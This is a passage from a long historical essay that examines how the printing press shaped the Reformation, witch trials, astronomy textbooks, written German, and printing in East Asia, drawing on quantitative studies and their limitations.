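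Rubin's estimates with ordinary controls and with the instrument both show that cities with early presses were more likely to be Protestant by 1560. It's hard to think of a reason why both would be wrong in the same direction. The size of the effect is much less certain, and could be 10 percentage points or 50.

Neither figure measures fragmentation. If every city had owned a press and turned Protestant, Europe would have exchanged one common church for another. Europe split because some cities became Protestant and others did not, even though their residents had often read the same pamphlets.

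### Rival printers and Luther's friends

Rubin counts a city as having a press whether it had one printer or twenty. According to Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold argue that competition between printers may have done as much to set off the Reformation as the press itself. A plausible reason is that a town's only printer could live on official commissions and had an incentive not to offend the bishop or council that paid for them. In a town with several printers, one who turned away a risky pamphlet would lose the sale to a competitor.

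The Reformation also depended on people who would act on printed arguments. In most cities it began with a few educated preachers, many of whom already held posts in the Church and could speak from the pulpit. Rubin and three other researchers later studied where such people came from. Their paper, *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020), reconstructs Luther's personal contacts from his surviving letters, a register of his travels and the enrollment lists of the University of Wittenberg. It includes only contacts made by the end of 1522, because the first cities formally adopted his reforms in 1523 and later contacts might have resulted from conversion.

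Of the towns in the Empire with any such contact, 36 percent were Protestant by 1530. Of those without one, only 6 percent were.

Konstanz and Überlingen, eight miles apart on Lake Constance, show how personal ties to Luther could help spread the Reformation. They were similar in size, both governed themselves, and neither had a press in 1500. Luther had exchanged letters with people in Konstanz, and after 1517 five young men from the town went to study at Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, took part in the public burning of the papal document against Luther. He came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and was elected to the council in 1525. Konstanz turned Protestant in 1527 and drove out its Catholic bishop, whose seat there should have made the town less receptive to Luther than Überlingen. Überlingen, which had no letters from Luther and no students at Wittenberg, burned his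 books in 1521, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

Much of the gap between 36 and 6 percent across the 300 cities reflects other differences between them. Becker and colleagues controlled for size, location, government, whether a city had a press and whether it had printed anything by Luther. After these controls, a contact with Luther was associated with a 12-point higher chance of being Protestant by 1530. The figure was 19 points for a visit from him, 14 for a letter and 10 for a student. Students who had come to Wittenberg before 1517, before Luther began his attack on the Church, made no difference. This suggests that the result does not simply come from towns with a habit of sending their sons to Wittenberg.

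The researchers also ran computer simulations on a map of trade routes linking 328 cities, 68 of which had turned Protestant by 1530. Each simulation began with Wittenberg and six nearby cities as Protestant:

- When a city converted only after two of its trading neighbors had done so, the movement never left the original seven.
- When only Luther's contacts could convert a city, 56 percent of the cities he had contact with would have had to convert to reach the true total. The real figure was 36 percent.
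- When his contacts and trading neighbors could both convert a city, a rate of 32 percent was enough.

These simulations make it plausible that Luther's friends started the movement in scattered places and that trade then spread it. They can't show that friends mattered more than print, because they don't model the influence of reading. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations are not proof, that the model includes no Catholic resistance, which in the Low Countries stopped the early movement in several cities where Luther had contacts, and that his contacts were not random. A sympathetic priest was presumably more likely both to write to Luther and to have sympathetic neighbors.

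The later *Competing social influence in contested diffusion* (Becker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2023) added the contacts of Erasmus of Rotterdam, the most famous scholar of the time, who criticized the Church but refused to leave it. Luther's network was associated with the Reformation spreading, and Erasmus's with it being held back. Erasmus was also one of the most widely printed authors in Europe, so both sides benefited from print.

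These findings give some support to Febvre and Martin's doubts about what books could do on their own. In Konstanz, Blarer argued for the ideas in the books. The findings also suggest why the same technology divided neighboring towns. Pamphlets reached almost everywhere within a few years, but far fewer towns had committed people who could win over a council.

### The witch-hunting manual

As the churches divided, printers also spread a theory of witchcraft that Catholics and Protestants came to share. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and put about half of them to death. People had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but medieval authorities had prosecuted its use only occasionally. In the fifteenth century, some theologians developed the more frightening theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and formed an organized conspiracy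 against Christian society.

Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, turned this theory into a practical manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum* or "Hammer of Witches", published in Speyer in 1487. He explained what witches were and how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. He approved of torture, hearsay evidence and indefinite detention, which courts did not normally allow. Church authorities had obstructed his earlier campaigns, so he addressed the book largely to princes and their judges, and added a papal bull and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne. Most books of the period had a single edition, but by 1650 printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions of the *Malleus*.

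Officials did use the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it as early as 1489, when considering charges against local residents, and the authorities in Trier cited it in the early 1580s to justify a wave of trials. Rulers could also hire a new kind of specialist, the witch commissioner, to run a persecution.

Three sociologists tested how far the *Malleus* could explain the spread of witch trials, using records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire. About a quarter of these cities held at least one trial. To study when each city adopted the idea, the researchers looked for what predicted its first trial between 1400 and 1650. For each year, they counted the editions of the *Malleus* printed in the previous ten years and measured how close the printers were to each city. They did the same for trials in other cities, and measured how well connected each city was by trade. They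 also accounted for religious battles, bad weather and the form of city government.

A rise of one standard deviation in recent editions, from an average of about 1.1 to about 2.8, was associated with 29.7 percent higher odds of a first trial. If a quarter of the cities held a first trial at some point over two and a half centuries, the average chance in any one year was about 1 in 1,000, and that increase would raise it to about 1.3 in 1,000. Distance from the place of printing had no relationship with trials.

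Other cities had a clearer influence. Trials elsewhere made a city more likely to start its own only if they were nearby. Cities with more trading partners also had higher odds of holding trials, by 27 percent for each standard deviation. The largest estimate is for how well connected those partners were, with each standard deviation associated with odds nearly thirteen times as high. That estimate is too unstable to take literally, because the measures of trade connection overlap and it changed a great deal when the researchers used them one at a time. But its direction is consistent with the result for nearby trials. Magistrates seem to have been more willing to adopt a costly and dangerous practice once they had seen other cities do it.

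The researchers found no effect of distance from the press. They interpret this as a sign that a copy of the *Malleus* was as persuasive 300 miles away as next door, whereas a neighbor's example weakened with distance. They also call distance a crude measure, since they know where each edition appeared but not how many copies it had or where they went.

In any given year, the count of recent editions is the same for all 553 cities, so the 29.7 percent comes from comparing years. It shows that cities were more likely to begin trials after a decade in which many editions of the *Malleus* were printed. But anything else that rose and fell at the same time, such as general fear of the devil, could have increased both the printing and the trials. The part of the study that compared cities in the same year used their distance from the printers, and it found no association. Rubin had an instrument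 to separate the effect of the press from the demand for it, but this study has none.

The sociologists acknowledge that printers may have been responding to demand, but reply that only five of the nine cities where printers issued the book held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. This is a good argument against purely local demand, but printers sold to a whole region. The sociologists also note that their data leave out trials in villages and small towns, that the records are probably fuller for the Rhineland than elsewhere, and that figures for cities can't show what any magistrate thought. They describe the association with printing as modest, and do not claim that the press created the theory or caused the first trials. The evidence for the book's influence comes at least as much from Nuremberg and Trier, where officials are known to have used it, as from the statistics.

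### Why one message divided the churches and the other crossed between them

Luther and Kramer both used print to spread a new account of what threatened Christians. Luther's readers divided into rival churches, while Kramer's theory of witchcraft gained followers among both Catholics and Protestants. The press itself can't explain this difference, since the two men used the same technology and often the same trade routes.

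A likelier explanation is that the two ideas affected people in power differently. When a city accepted the Reformation, its clergy lost their privileges and usually their property, so Luther had determined opponents wherever he had supporters. Neither church lost anything by accepting Kramer's theory of witchcraft, and magistrates gained new powers over people who were mostly unable to resist. The theory also fitted what educated Catholics and Protestants already believed about the devil. Once the churches had separated, each was also anxious to show that it was the one defending a godly society.

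The theory was also hard to disprove. Tycho could compare his printed tables with the sky and find them wrong. But a magistrate who followed Kramer's instructions tortured the accused until they confessed, and their confessions seemed to confirm the book. More trials produced more apparent proof, which officials in the next town could cite whatever their religion.

Print helped push Catholic and Protestant cities further apart on doctrine while bringing some of their officials' beliefs about witches closer together. How close they came is unknown. Historians have documented that both Catholics and Protestants used the theory of witchcraft, but the sociologists' main model does not include which church each city belonged to. Trials are also a poor measure of belief. A council could fully accept the *Malleus* and never find a suspect, and about three-quarters of the cities have no recorded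 trial.

City governments mattered in both the Reformation and the witch trials. Free imperial cities were more likely than others to turn Protestant, and they also had nearly six times the odds of starting witch trials. Their councils could choose a church or accept Kramer's claims without a prince overruling them. Independence did not always lead to trials, however. Hanseatic cities, which merchants largely ran, had 82 percent lower odds of a first trial, though they were also farther from the places that printed Kramer's book.

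## Print and scientific agreement: the evidence of surviving books

Surviving books give a much more detailed record of what a city's residents read than its choice of church does. Historians can compare textbooks used in Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and if the passages and tables match, teachers in those cities were at least giving their students the same material.

The largest project of this kind, the Sphaera project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, follows a single textbook, the *Tractatus de sphaera* ("Treatise on the Sphere"). Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote it in thirteenth-century Paris as a short introduction to the Earth-centered universe, and universities across Europe made it required reading for first-year students. It was first printed in 1472. Printers soon added commentaries and other treatises, until "the sphere" became the name of a whole subject.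 The project has collected 359 editions from 1472 to 1650, about 76,000 pages in all. Most are in Latin, and many are in octavo, a small format that students could afford.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Historical insights at scale* that these editions amounted to about 350,000 copies. They assume an average of 1,000 copies per edition, because nobody has systematic records of the print runs.

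### Passages that recur

*The Emergence of Epistemic Communities in the Sphaera Corpus* (Valleriani, Kräutli and colleagues, 2019) compares the books by dividing them into "text parts", passages of at least a paragraph that each cover one subject. It identifies 563 parts, of which 239 appeared again in a later year. One of these was a letter by Philipp Melanchthon, Luther's close colleague at Wittenberg, defending astrology. It first appeared alongside Sacrobosco's treatise in 1531, and printers reissued it 64 times.

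The researchers then linked an earlier edition to a later one if both contained the same part, or if both contained translations of it or commentaries on it. They measured each edition's influence as a share:

influence = later editions linked to it ÷ all later editions

A book's influence is the percentage of later editions that have a link to it. If 200 editions followed a book and 110 had a link to it, its influence would be 55 percent. The editions of the 1470s and early 1480s score about 15 percent. An edition printed in Venice in 1488 scores about 55 percent, and two from Wittenberg score 34 percent (1531) and 59 percent (1538).

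Joseph Klug, who also worked for Luther, printed both Wittenberg editions, which contained little new material. The 1531 book combined Sacrobosco's treatise with Melanchthon's letter, a short poem and a chapter from a fifteenth-century digest of Ptolemy. In 1538 Klug added a guide to calculating the date of Easter, a rhyme for memorizing church feasts and a chapter by al-Farghani, an astronomer who wrote in Arabic in 833. He also replaced Sacrobosco's text with an expanded version by an anonymous editor. Valleriani and colleagues conclude that publishers did more than authors to change what students learned, by choosing which old texts to print together.

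Catholic printers copied these Lutheran textbooks. In 1561 a printer in Antwerp reproduced the 1538 edition exactly, adding only a dedication to an abbot. Printers in Venice and Paris borrowed from Wittenberg too. Another text spread from Frankfurt, where in 1549 Hartmann Beyer published questions and answers for students preparing for exams. A Wittenberg printer issued it in 1550 and a Paris printer in 1551. Wittenberg was therefore a source of both religious division and a common astronomy course, in which a Catholic teacher could use a Lutheran's selection of Ptolemy.

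Valleriani and colleagues call the years from 1531 to 1600 a period of divergence because several families of editions competed. But the newer families reused their material more often. The family that began in Venice in 1488 had 128 text parts that appeared 411 times in total, about three times each. The family that began with the 1538 edition had 49 parts that appeared 419 times in total, nearly nine times each. Although students could choose among more kinds of book, many of those books contained the same few passages.

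Some of this repetition may not reflect new printing. Publishers sometimes printed a large stock at once and sold it over several years, changing only the date on the title page. The project could not yet distinguish these reissues from new editions in its data.

### What a link means

Zamani, Tejedor and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution and transformation of early modern cosmological knowledge*, extended the network to include books that left out Sacrobosco's treatise but covered mostly the same subjects in a similar order. They found 23,586 linked pairs among 356 editions, about 37 percent of all possible pairs. A computer program sorted the editions into five main groups and a sixth of only ten books, with many links within groups and few between them. Zamani and colleagues attribute the textbooks' growing similarity to the dominance of a few book producers, with Wittenberg as the model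 others imitated.

According to their abstract, the most influential books introduced knowledge that almost all later ones adopted. This seems too strong, because the highest influence score in the 2019 study was 59 percent. A link between two books also does not prove that one borrowed from the other, since both may have copied a third.

A link does not prove agreement either. About 65 percent of the linked pairs contain different commentaries on the same original text, and a commentary could attack the text as well as support it. Only 24 percent share an identical original passage. The researchers describe one of the main groups, 85 books without Sacrobosco's treatise, as often containing different arguments and views. The network is therefore stronger evidence that European students had a common syllabus than that their textbooks reached the same conclusions. A common syllabus still matters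 for shared belief, because people who have studied the same questions and authorities can at least understand one another's objections.

### Comparing the tables by machine

Numerical tables are better evidence of agreement on content, because two astronomers who print the same numbers are using the same calculation. The Sphaera books have 9,793 pages with tables, too many for the few specialists who can read them. The same table may also fill one page in one book and nine in another.

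Eberle and colleagues trained a neural network to find single digits on a page, and it recognized 96 percent of them correctly in a test. They then joined neighboring digits into pairs and counted how often each pair from 00 to 99 occurred. A page listing the numbers 12, 25, 25 and 51, for example, has one 12, two 25s and one 51, however the printer arranged the columns. The method treats pages with similar counts as likely copies of the same table. On a table the researchers had already identified by hand, it grouped the pages with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for a standard image-recognition network.

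They used these groups to calculate how varied each city's tables were. Their measure, entropy, is zero when every page carries the same table and rises as a city prints more different ones. For example, a city that prints the same table on four pages has an entropy of 0, while a city that prints a different table on each of four pages has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four pages. To compare cities that printed different amounts, they subtracted the maximum from each city's entropy, which would give these two cities scores of −2 and 0.

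Wittenberg's tables were especially uniform, which the researchers attribute to political control over teaching there after the Reformation. Frankfurt's were uniform because 13 of its 17 editions were reprints of two books. An earlier version of the study, *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), reports more variety in Venice, whose printers sold to many different markets.

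The change over time is harder to interpret. Variety fell sharply between 1540 and 1560 among pages dense with numbers, but the fall disappears without one group of tables by Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, whose publishers had brought out several editions in quick succession. One author's commercial success can therefore look like growing agreement across Europe. The wider case for a unified mathematical culture depends more on the copying of Wittenberg textbooks in other cities.

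Eberle and colleagues argue that mathematical knowledge spread faster in the last decades of the sixteenth century, mainly because the French Royal Chair of Mathematics and the Collegio Romano, the Jesuits' college in Rome, were competing to spread it. Their rivalry made textbooks more alike, since publishers had good reason to imitate books that were already selling and rival teachers still had to cover the same required subject. This is a historical interpretation of the pattern, however. Comparing the tables can show where copies appeared, but not what would have happened without the rivalry, because the comparison includes no similar period without it.

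Tables of climate zones show how the shared material changed. Ancient geographers divided the habitable world into seven "climate zones" according to the length of the longest day, with the northernmost ending around Paris. After European voyages showed that people lived well beyond these limits, astronomers drew up a table of 24 zones reaching from the equator to the polar circle. Another version added just two zones to the old seven, enough to include Wittenberg. The 24-zone table spread mostly in books that also printed the old one. Authors introduced the new scheme as an extension of the ancient one, so readers could use it without rejecting an authority.

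The other table gave the Sun's position in the zodiac as ancient writers would have seen it. Greek and Roman authors often indicated when events happened by the positions of the Sun and stars, and students could use the table to work out the dates. Eberle and colleagues conclude that Europeans eventually shared this method of calculation, even if not a single chronology. It is less clear how far the table spread, since the 2023 version of their study found it only in northern Germany.

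### What was taught before print, and what teachers believed

None of these studies can show that print made astronomy teaching more uniform. Hundreds of handwritten copies of Sacrobosco's treatise survive, but nobody has made a census of them, so the researchers left them out. Universities had adopted the book long before 1472. Printers may therefore have spread an existing agreement to more students without making it stronger, as Grafton's point about stable manuscripts suggests.

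Textbooks also record what teachers taught, which may differ from what they or their students believed. Galileo taught Sacrobosco's Earth-centered astronomy at the University of Padua in the 1590s. In 1597 he wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that he had accepted Copernicus's Sun-centered theory for years but had not dared to publish his arguments for it. A historian who had only his teaching materials would wrongly count him as a supporter of Earth-centered astronomy.

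Another problem is that the project collected only editions of Sacrobosco's treatise and close imitations of it, so a textbook that broke with the tradition and put the Sun at the center would not appear in the data. The collection can show that the old course spread and then declined after about 1600, but not what replaced it.

### Why astronomers took so long to accept a moving Earth

The common course wrongly taught that the Earth stands still. Copernicus published his case for a moving Earth in 1543, but production of Sphaera textbooks peaked between about 1560 and 1585, and the last one in the collection appeared in 1650. Astronomers read and annotated Copernicus's book and used it to improve their predictions, but by 1600 no more than a dozen serious astronomers had rejected a stationary Earth, according to Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* (2014). Most were waiting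 to judge the theory because it lacked observational support, according to APS's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* (2000).

Those who denied that the Earth moves had strong scientific objections. Nobody could explain what would drive something as heavy as the Earth through space, whereas astronomers since Aristotle had assumed that the heavens were made of a special substance that naturally moved in circles. Tycho Brahe, whose observations were the best of the age, raised another objection, based on the size of the stars.

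If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over six months as we look at them from opposite sides of the orbit. This effect is called parallax. The size of the shift equals the angle that the Earth's orbit would fill if seen from the star. Since the star is equally far from us in both calculations, simple geometry gives, for such small angles:

true width of the star ÷ width of the Earth's orbit = apparent width of the star ÷ its six-month shift

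Suppose a star looks one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) wide, and an observer who could detect a shift of one arcminute sees none as the Earth orbits the Sun. The shift must be smaller than the star's apparent width, so the star must be wider than the Earth's orbit. Tycho thought this absurd, because even the smallest star would be far larger than the Sun. The mathematics was correct, but the stars' apparent width is an optical effect, caused by light waves spreading as they pass through the eye or a telescope. Astronomers did not yet know that light behaves as a wave. Christoph Rothmann, a Copernican, could only answer Tycho that an infinite God was free to make stars as large as he liked.

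In 1588 Tycho proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. For the planets, it was mathematically equivalent to Copernicus's system. It also made it much harder for any single observation to settle the dispute:

| Evidence | Ptolemy | Tycho | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible shift in the stars | Fits | Fits | Seems to require gigantic stars |
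| Phases of Venus, seen by Galileo with a telescope | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Newton's physics, published in 1687 | Contradicts | Contradicts | Explains how the Earth can move |
| Shift of a star, measured by Friedrich Bessel in 1838 | Contradicts | Contradicts | Fits |

Galileo's discoveries ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho's. Johann Georg Locher, for example, illustrated how the phases of Venus showed that it circles the Sun but still argued against Copernicus, according to Church Life Journal's *Science against Copernicus in the Age of Galileo*. In the mid-seventeenth century, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli repeated the argument about star sizes with a telescope. The stars looked smaller than Tycho had thought, but Riccioli still saw no shift in their positions, even though a telescope should have revealed a smaller one. If the Earth circled the Sun, the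 stars therefore had to be even farther away than Tycho had calculated, and still enormous. Riccioli also argued that a rotating Earth should deflect falling objects, an effect that nobody detected until the nineteenth century.

Owen Gingerich, a Harvard historian of astronomy, attributes the delay to the time it took to develop instruments that could supply the evidence, Times Higher Education reported. The Catholic Church's condemnation of Copernicus's theory in 1616 also discouraged Catholics from defending it, and Riccioli was a Jesuit. But the ban can't be the main reason for the delay, because most astronomers had already rejected the theory for decades by then, including Tycho, who was a Lutheran.

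That explains why astronomers were slow to accept the theory, but not why they accepted it when they did. In 1674, 131 years after Copernicus's book, Robert Hooke of the Royal Society wrote that nobody had yet found certain proof either way. Yet a growing majority of scientists had already accepted that the Earth moves, 13 years before Newton published his physics and 164 years before Bessel's measurement. History Today's *Weighing up Galileo's Evidence* attributes this to the skeptics dying. Generational change may have helped, but it doesn't explain why younger astronomers preferred Copernicus to Tycho. A likely reason is that Kepler had used Tycho's own observations of Mars to show that planets move in ellipses, and Kepler's tables predicted their positions much better than earlier ones. Newton then explained why the planets move that way.

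Print helped this process, as Eisenstein argued, by giving astronomers the same observations and arguments. But it could not supply evidence that nobody had yet collected. For most of the first century after Copernicus, astronomers widely agreed that the Earth stood still, which was wrong but reasonable given the evidence they had.

### A common written German

The astronomy textbooks connected a small Latin-reading public across many countries. In the same decades, Luther and other reformers used the press to draw German speakers closer together in their own language.

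*The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) studies this change using 114,738 works from the Empire, drawn from a catalog of known printed works. Only 33 percent of those printed in the decade before the Reformation were in a vernacular, meaning an everyday language rather than Latin. This is surprising, since more people could read German than Latin and printers wanted to make money. Binzel and colleagues argue that written German was too costly to develop because it had no standard spelling or grammar, and no single printer could expect to profit from creating them. The Church and secular rulers also benefited from Latin and had little reason to pay for an alternative.

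To estimate the effect of the Reformation, the researchers compared cities that became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic:

effect = change in Protestant cities − change in Catholic cities

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any change that influenced both groups equally, such as cheaper paper. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the Reformation.

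In the first decade after 1517, output of vernacular religious works rose by 50 percent more in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones, relative to the level before the Reformation. For non-religious works, the difference averaged 26 percent over three decades. Catholic cities also printed more vernacular religious works, and by 1558 to 1577 their output was more than 50 percent above its earlier level. The Reformation's effect on the whole Empire was therefore probably larger than the difference between the two groups.

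Binzel and colleagues found little sign that cities already interested in vernacular books were more likely to turn Protestant, which could otherwise explain the gap in vernacular printing. Cities that later turned Protestant and those that did not had printed similar numbers of vernacular works before 1517. The gap opened only after the Reformation, while output of Latin works followed similar trends in both groups before and after 1517.

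Competition seems to have made Latin less dominant. Catholic cities near a Protestant city increased their religious printing in the vernacular more than those farther away, perhaps because the Church found it harder to keep religious debate in Latin when readers could get German pamphlets from a neighboring town.

Luther also made German easier to write for a wide audience. Earlier Bible translators had often followed the Latin word for word in a local dialect, and parts of the result made no sense. Luther worked from the Greek and Hebrew, consulted other scholars about vocabulary, and aimed for written German that people in many regions could follow. Among German-speaking Protestant cities, those with dialects close to Wittenberg's increased their vernacular printing the most. Binzel and colleagues take this as evidence that his version made a common standard easier to adopt. The result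 fits that explanation, but it measures how many books each city printed, not whether the books' spelling and grammar became more alike. Printers in cities with dialects like Luther's may simply have found his books easier to sell.

Schools helped the change last. Luther urged town councils to provide basic schooling for girls as well as boys. In the printing cities with good records, the number of German-language schools rose from 35 in 1517 to 172 in 1600, and it rose much more strongly in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones.

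Even so, standardization was slow. Latin works outnumbered vernacular ones again toward the end of the sixteenth century, and linguists place the lasting shift to German in the middle of the seventeenth. The first comprehensive German dictionary did not begin to appear until 1852. The move away from Latin also made books harder to read abroad. Luther's German pamphlets needed a translator to reach readers in Venice and Paris, unlike Melanchthon's astronomy textbooks from Wittenberg, which were in Latin.

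## The same technology in different societies

Most of the evidence so far comes from the Holy Roman Empire and its neighbors. If the press by itself divided Western Christendom, other societies that printed on a large scale should have divided too. If Johns is right that the surrounding institutions determined print's effects, those effects should differ from place to place.

### Germany as the exception

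The historian Andrew Pettegree, who led a team that cataloged sixteenth-century books from across Europe, writes in *Print and the Reformation* (2017) that a natural affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated." Before Luther, the Catholic Church was the printers' most reliable customer. Half of the books they published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books or devotional works. The Leipzig printer Melchior Lotter printed the confessors' manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther, and in 1518 he printed the first Catholic attack on Luther. A year later Lotter saw that Luther's books would make money too, and sent his son to Wittenberg with good typefaces to print them.

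Pettegree and Matthew Hall argued in an essay that historians had mistaken Germany for the European norm. Philip Benedict wrote in a 2010 review of *The French Book and the European Book World*, which includes the essay, that no other land had as dense and decentralized a network of presses as Germany, or as many artists to illustrate pamphlets. A prince who banned Luther's books could not stop a printer in the next territory from printing them. Wittenberg, whose ruler protected Luther, had produced about eight books a year before 1517. Over the next thirty years it averaged ninety a year, and Luther and his circle wrote more than half of them.

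Wittenberg's printers displayed Luther's name and the name of the town on their title pages because both attracted buyers. In France, England and the Low Countries, those names could get a printer or reader killed. Printers there left their own names off Luther's works and disguised them as ordinary Catholic devotional books. The disguise worked so well that scholars have only recently recognized some of the books as his. A disguised book could still persuade its reader, but he had no way to tell from it that thousands of strangers were reading the same author.

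England's printers worked almost entirely in London, where the Crown could watch them. History of Information's *Pettegree's Summary of Printed Outputs Throughout Europe, 1450-1600* gives 15,127 books for England and 94,000 for Germany. Germany had several times as many people, which explains much of that gap, but not why English printing was so concentrated in London. In the standard catalog of early English books, Pettegree (2008), *Centre and Periphery in the European Book World*, found 469 from English towns outside London and Westminster, compared with 1,122 from presses abroad. While the Crown opposed Protestantism, Protestants had to smuggle in most of their books. Benedict thinks this helps explain why the English Reformation was slow and came from above.

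France had large printing centers in Paris and Lyon, but its kings banned Lutheran books. From 1539 to 1560, most Protestant books in French came from Geneva, just across the border, and peddlers carried them over the mountains in baskets. When royal control weakened in 1561 and 1562, Protestant presses multiplied inside France. Printers in Caen left their names off the books they made for local congregations, so the magistrates could pretend not to know who had printed them. Over the next decade, more than four in five Protestant books in French were printed in France.

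French Catholics then overtook Protestants in print, and by the late 1560s were easily outpublishing them across France. *Lyon Publishing in the Age of Catholic Revival, 1565-1600* (Hall, 2005) uses a database of almost 6,000 editions from Lyon, which Protestants had briefly governed at the start of France's religious wars. Catholics regained the city, the Jesuits arrived in 1565, and within a decade its presses were issuing a steady stream of violent pamphlets against Protestants. In Germany, by contrast, the Catholic Church had been reluctant to argue in the everyday language, according to Fordham University's report of a lecture by Pettegree. That reluctance may explain some of Luther's advantage in print.

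These counts depend on which books survive and how hard people have looked for them. Hall found only one to three copies of most of his editions, and his search increased the number of known Lyon editions for the period by just over a third. A similar search elsewhere could change the comparison between countries, though probably not the difference between Germany's many printing towns and England's one.

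The outcome was different again in the Low Countries, where Charles V allowed no Lutheran preaching. When a delegation from Antwerp asked Luther in 1530 to bless their plan for a church, he told them to conform or leave. Dutch Protestants later relied on presses in Emden, a German town near the border. After the northern provinces broke away from Spain, the Calvinist church was privileged, but the authorities did not require attendance and gradually tolerated other faiths. Dutch printers sold furious religious pamphlets, but Pettegree argues that small books of private devotion were more typical of the trade. A 1643 newspaper advertisement listed eight such books by one Amsterdam preacher, and nobody has found a copy of any of those editions.

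### China: one curriculum and many publishers

Chinese printers had been printing books for at least six centuries before Gutenberg, mostly with carved wooden blocks. A copyist wrote two pages on thin paper, and a carver pasted the sheet face down on a block and cut away the wood around the characters. A printer then inked the block, laid paper on it and rubbed the back with a brush. This method needed no press and no stock of type, which for Chinese would have meant many thousands of characters. A publisher could print fifty copies, store the blocks and print more when those had sold. A European printer needed his type for the next job, so he had to guess in advance how many copies he could sell.

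Buddhists were among the first to use woodblock printing, because they believed reproducing sacred texts earned religious merit. The oldest surviving complete printed book with a date is a copy of the Diamond Sutra from 868, which a man named Wang Jie had made for free distribution on behalf of his parents. In 971 the first Song emperor ordered an edition of the whole Buddhist canon, which took twelve years and about 130,000 blocks.

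The state also printed the books that candidates studied for the civil service examinations. Between 932 and 953, officials under the minister Feng Dao printed the Confucian classics with approved commentaries, continuing through three changes of dynasty. In 1313 the government made the philosopher Zhu Xi's commentaries the standard for the examinations, and in 1415 the Ming court completed an official compendium and sent it to schools. Hundreds of thousands of men across the empire studied the same passages, whatever dialect they spoke.

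But the examinations were older than the printed classics. As with Sacrobosco's astronomy textbook, printing may have spread an existing curriculum to more students without making it more uniform. We can also infer little from this case about most of the population, who never studied for the examinations.

Commercial publishing in China grew quickly from the middle of the sixteenth century. According to University of California Press's summary of a collection edited by Cynthia Brokaw and Kai-wing Chow, there were rural as well as urban publishing centers, a widening audience, and specialist markets for fiction, drama and genealogies. Examination guides sold especially well. Chow has argued that the scholars who wrote them for commercial publishers increasingly departed from Zhu Xi's interpretations, so the market for guides to a common curriculum also helped to make that curriculum less uniform.

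Some Chinese publishers printed open dissent. Li Zhi, a retired official who mocked conventional Confucians, published *A Book to Burn* in 1590. In 1602 the emperor ordered Li's arrest and had his books burned, and Li killed himself in prison. Publishers kept reissuing his works and selling forgeries under his name. Followers of Luo Qing, a former soldier, printed his scriptures in 1509 and formed a religious movement that survived repeated bans.

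Li Zhi and Luo Qing had readers, but no provincial ruler adopted their teachings and defended them with an army. The Taiping rebels were dissenters who did hold territory. Their leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the examinations and concluded, partly from a printed tract by a Chinese Christian convert, that he was the younger brother of Jesus. After his followers captured Nanjing in 1853, they used woodblocks to print their own version of the Bible and held examinations on it, teaching a rival curriculum with the same tools that had spread the official one. The war killed at least 20 million people before the Qing government won in 1864.

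### Korea: metal type without a book market

Korean printers used movable metal type before Gutenberg. The oldest surviving book made with it is a Buddhist work from 1377. In 1403 King Taejong set up a royal foundry, and his successors had new sets of type cast over the next four centuries. The court usually printed a few hundred copies or fewer of a work and gave them to officials and schools. If more were needed, provincial governments carved woodblocks from the court's edition. Type suited this system because it let the court print many titles in small numbers.

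Korea had few commercial publishers before the seventeenth century. Officials proposed a bookshop in the capital several times in the sixteenth century, but the court never opened one. In 1577 some residents of Seoul began printing the court gazette, which clerks normally copied by hand, and selling it to subscribers. King Seonjo closed the business within months and punished about thirty people. Metal type alone therefore did not create a news-reading public, even though some people were willing to print news and others to buy it.

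The court's control produced a common canon, but Korea's scholar-officials still disagreed. They had split into hostile factions by 1575. When King Hyojong died in 1659, the factions fought over whether his stepmother should wear mourning for one year or three, which depended on whether she should treat him as an eldest son. Both sides cited the same Confucian texts on ritual, but there was nobody whose interpretation they all accepted. The argument continued for years and helped decide which faction held power.

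### Japan: common knowledge under censorship

Japanese monasteries had printed Buddhist texts for centuries before commercial publishing developed in Kyoto, Osaka and Edo (now Tokyo) in the seventeenth century. Japanese printers began using movable type in the 1590s, after soldiers brought some back from an invasion of Korea and Jesuit missionaries imported a European press. Within about fifty years most publishers had returned to woodblocks, which made it easier to reproduce flowing handwriting, pronunciation guides and pictures.

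The historian Mary Elizabeth Berry thinks this trade gave readers a common picture of their country. By 1600 Japan was emerging from a century of civil war. Its new rulers surveyed farmland across the islands and expressed the value of each plot as an amount of rice, so that officials could compare a lord's domain with a village's fields. In *Japan in Print* (2006), Berry argues that private writers applied the same habit of classifying and counting to other subjects, publishing maps, travel guides, city directories, farming manuals and lists of government officials. These writers assumed that their readers already knew certain things, and so their books turned strangers into an "us" with common frames of reference. This resembles Anderson's account of newspapers and nations, but the Japanese readers lived under a government that allowed no open political debate.

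The art historian Timon Screech questions how open this common knowledge was. His review of Berry's *Japan in Print* in Reviews in History objects that she neglects manuscripts, although the land surveys and most maps were never printed. The shogunate, Japan's military government, barred whole subjects from print. Maps of Edo left the shogun's castle blank. A long 1793 account of Russia, based on the memories of a castaway who had met Catherine the Great, circulated widely, but only in manuscript. In 1758 the government executed the storyteller Baba Bunkō, whose tales of life in the shogun's castle had also circulated in manuscript. Screech also doubts that Berry's readers formed a nation, since much of what educated Japanese read was Chinese.

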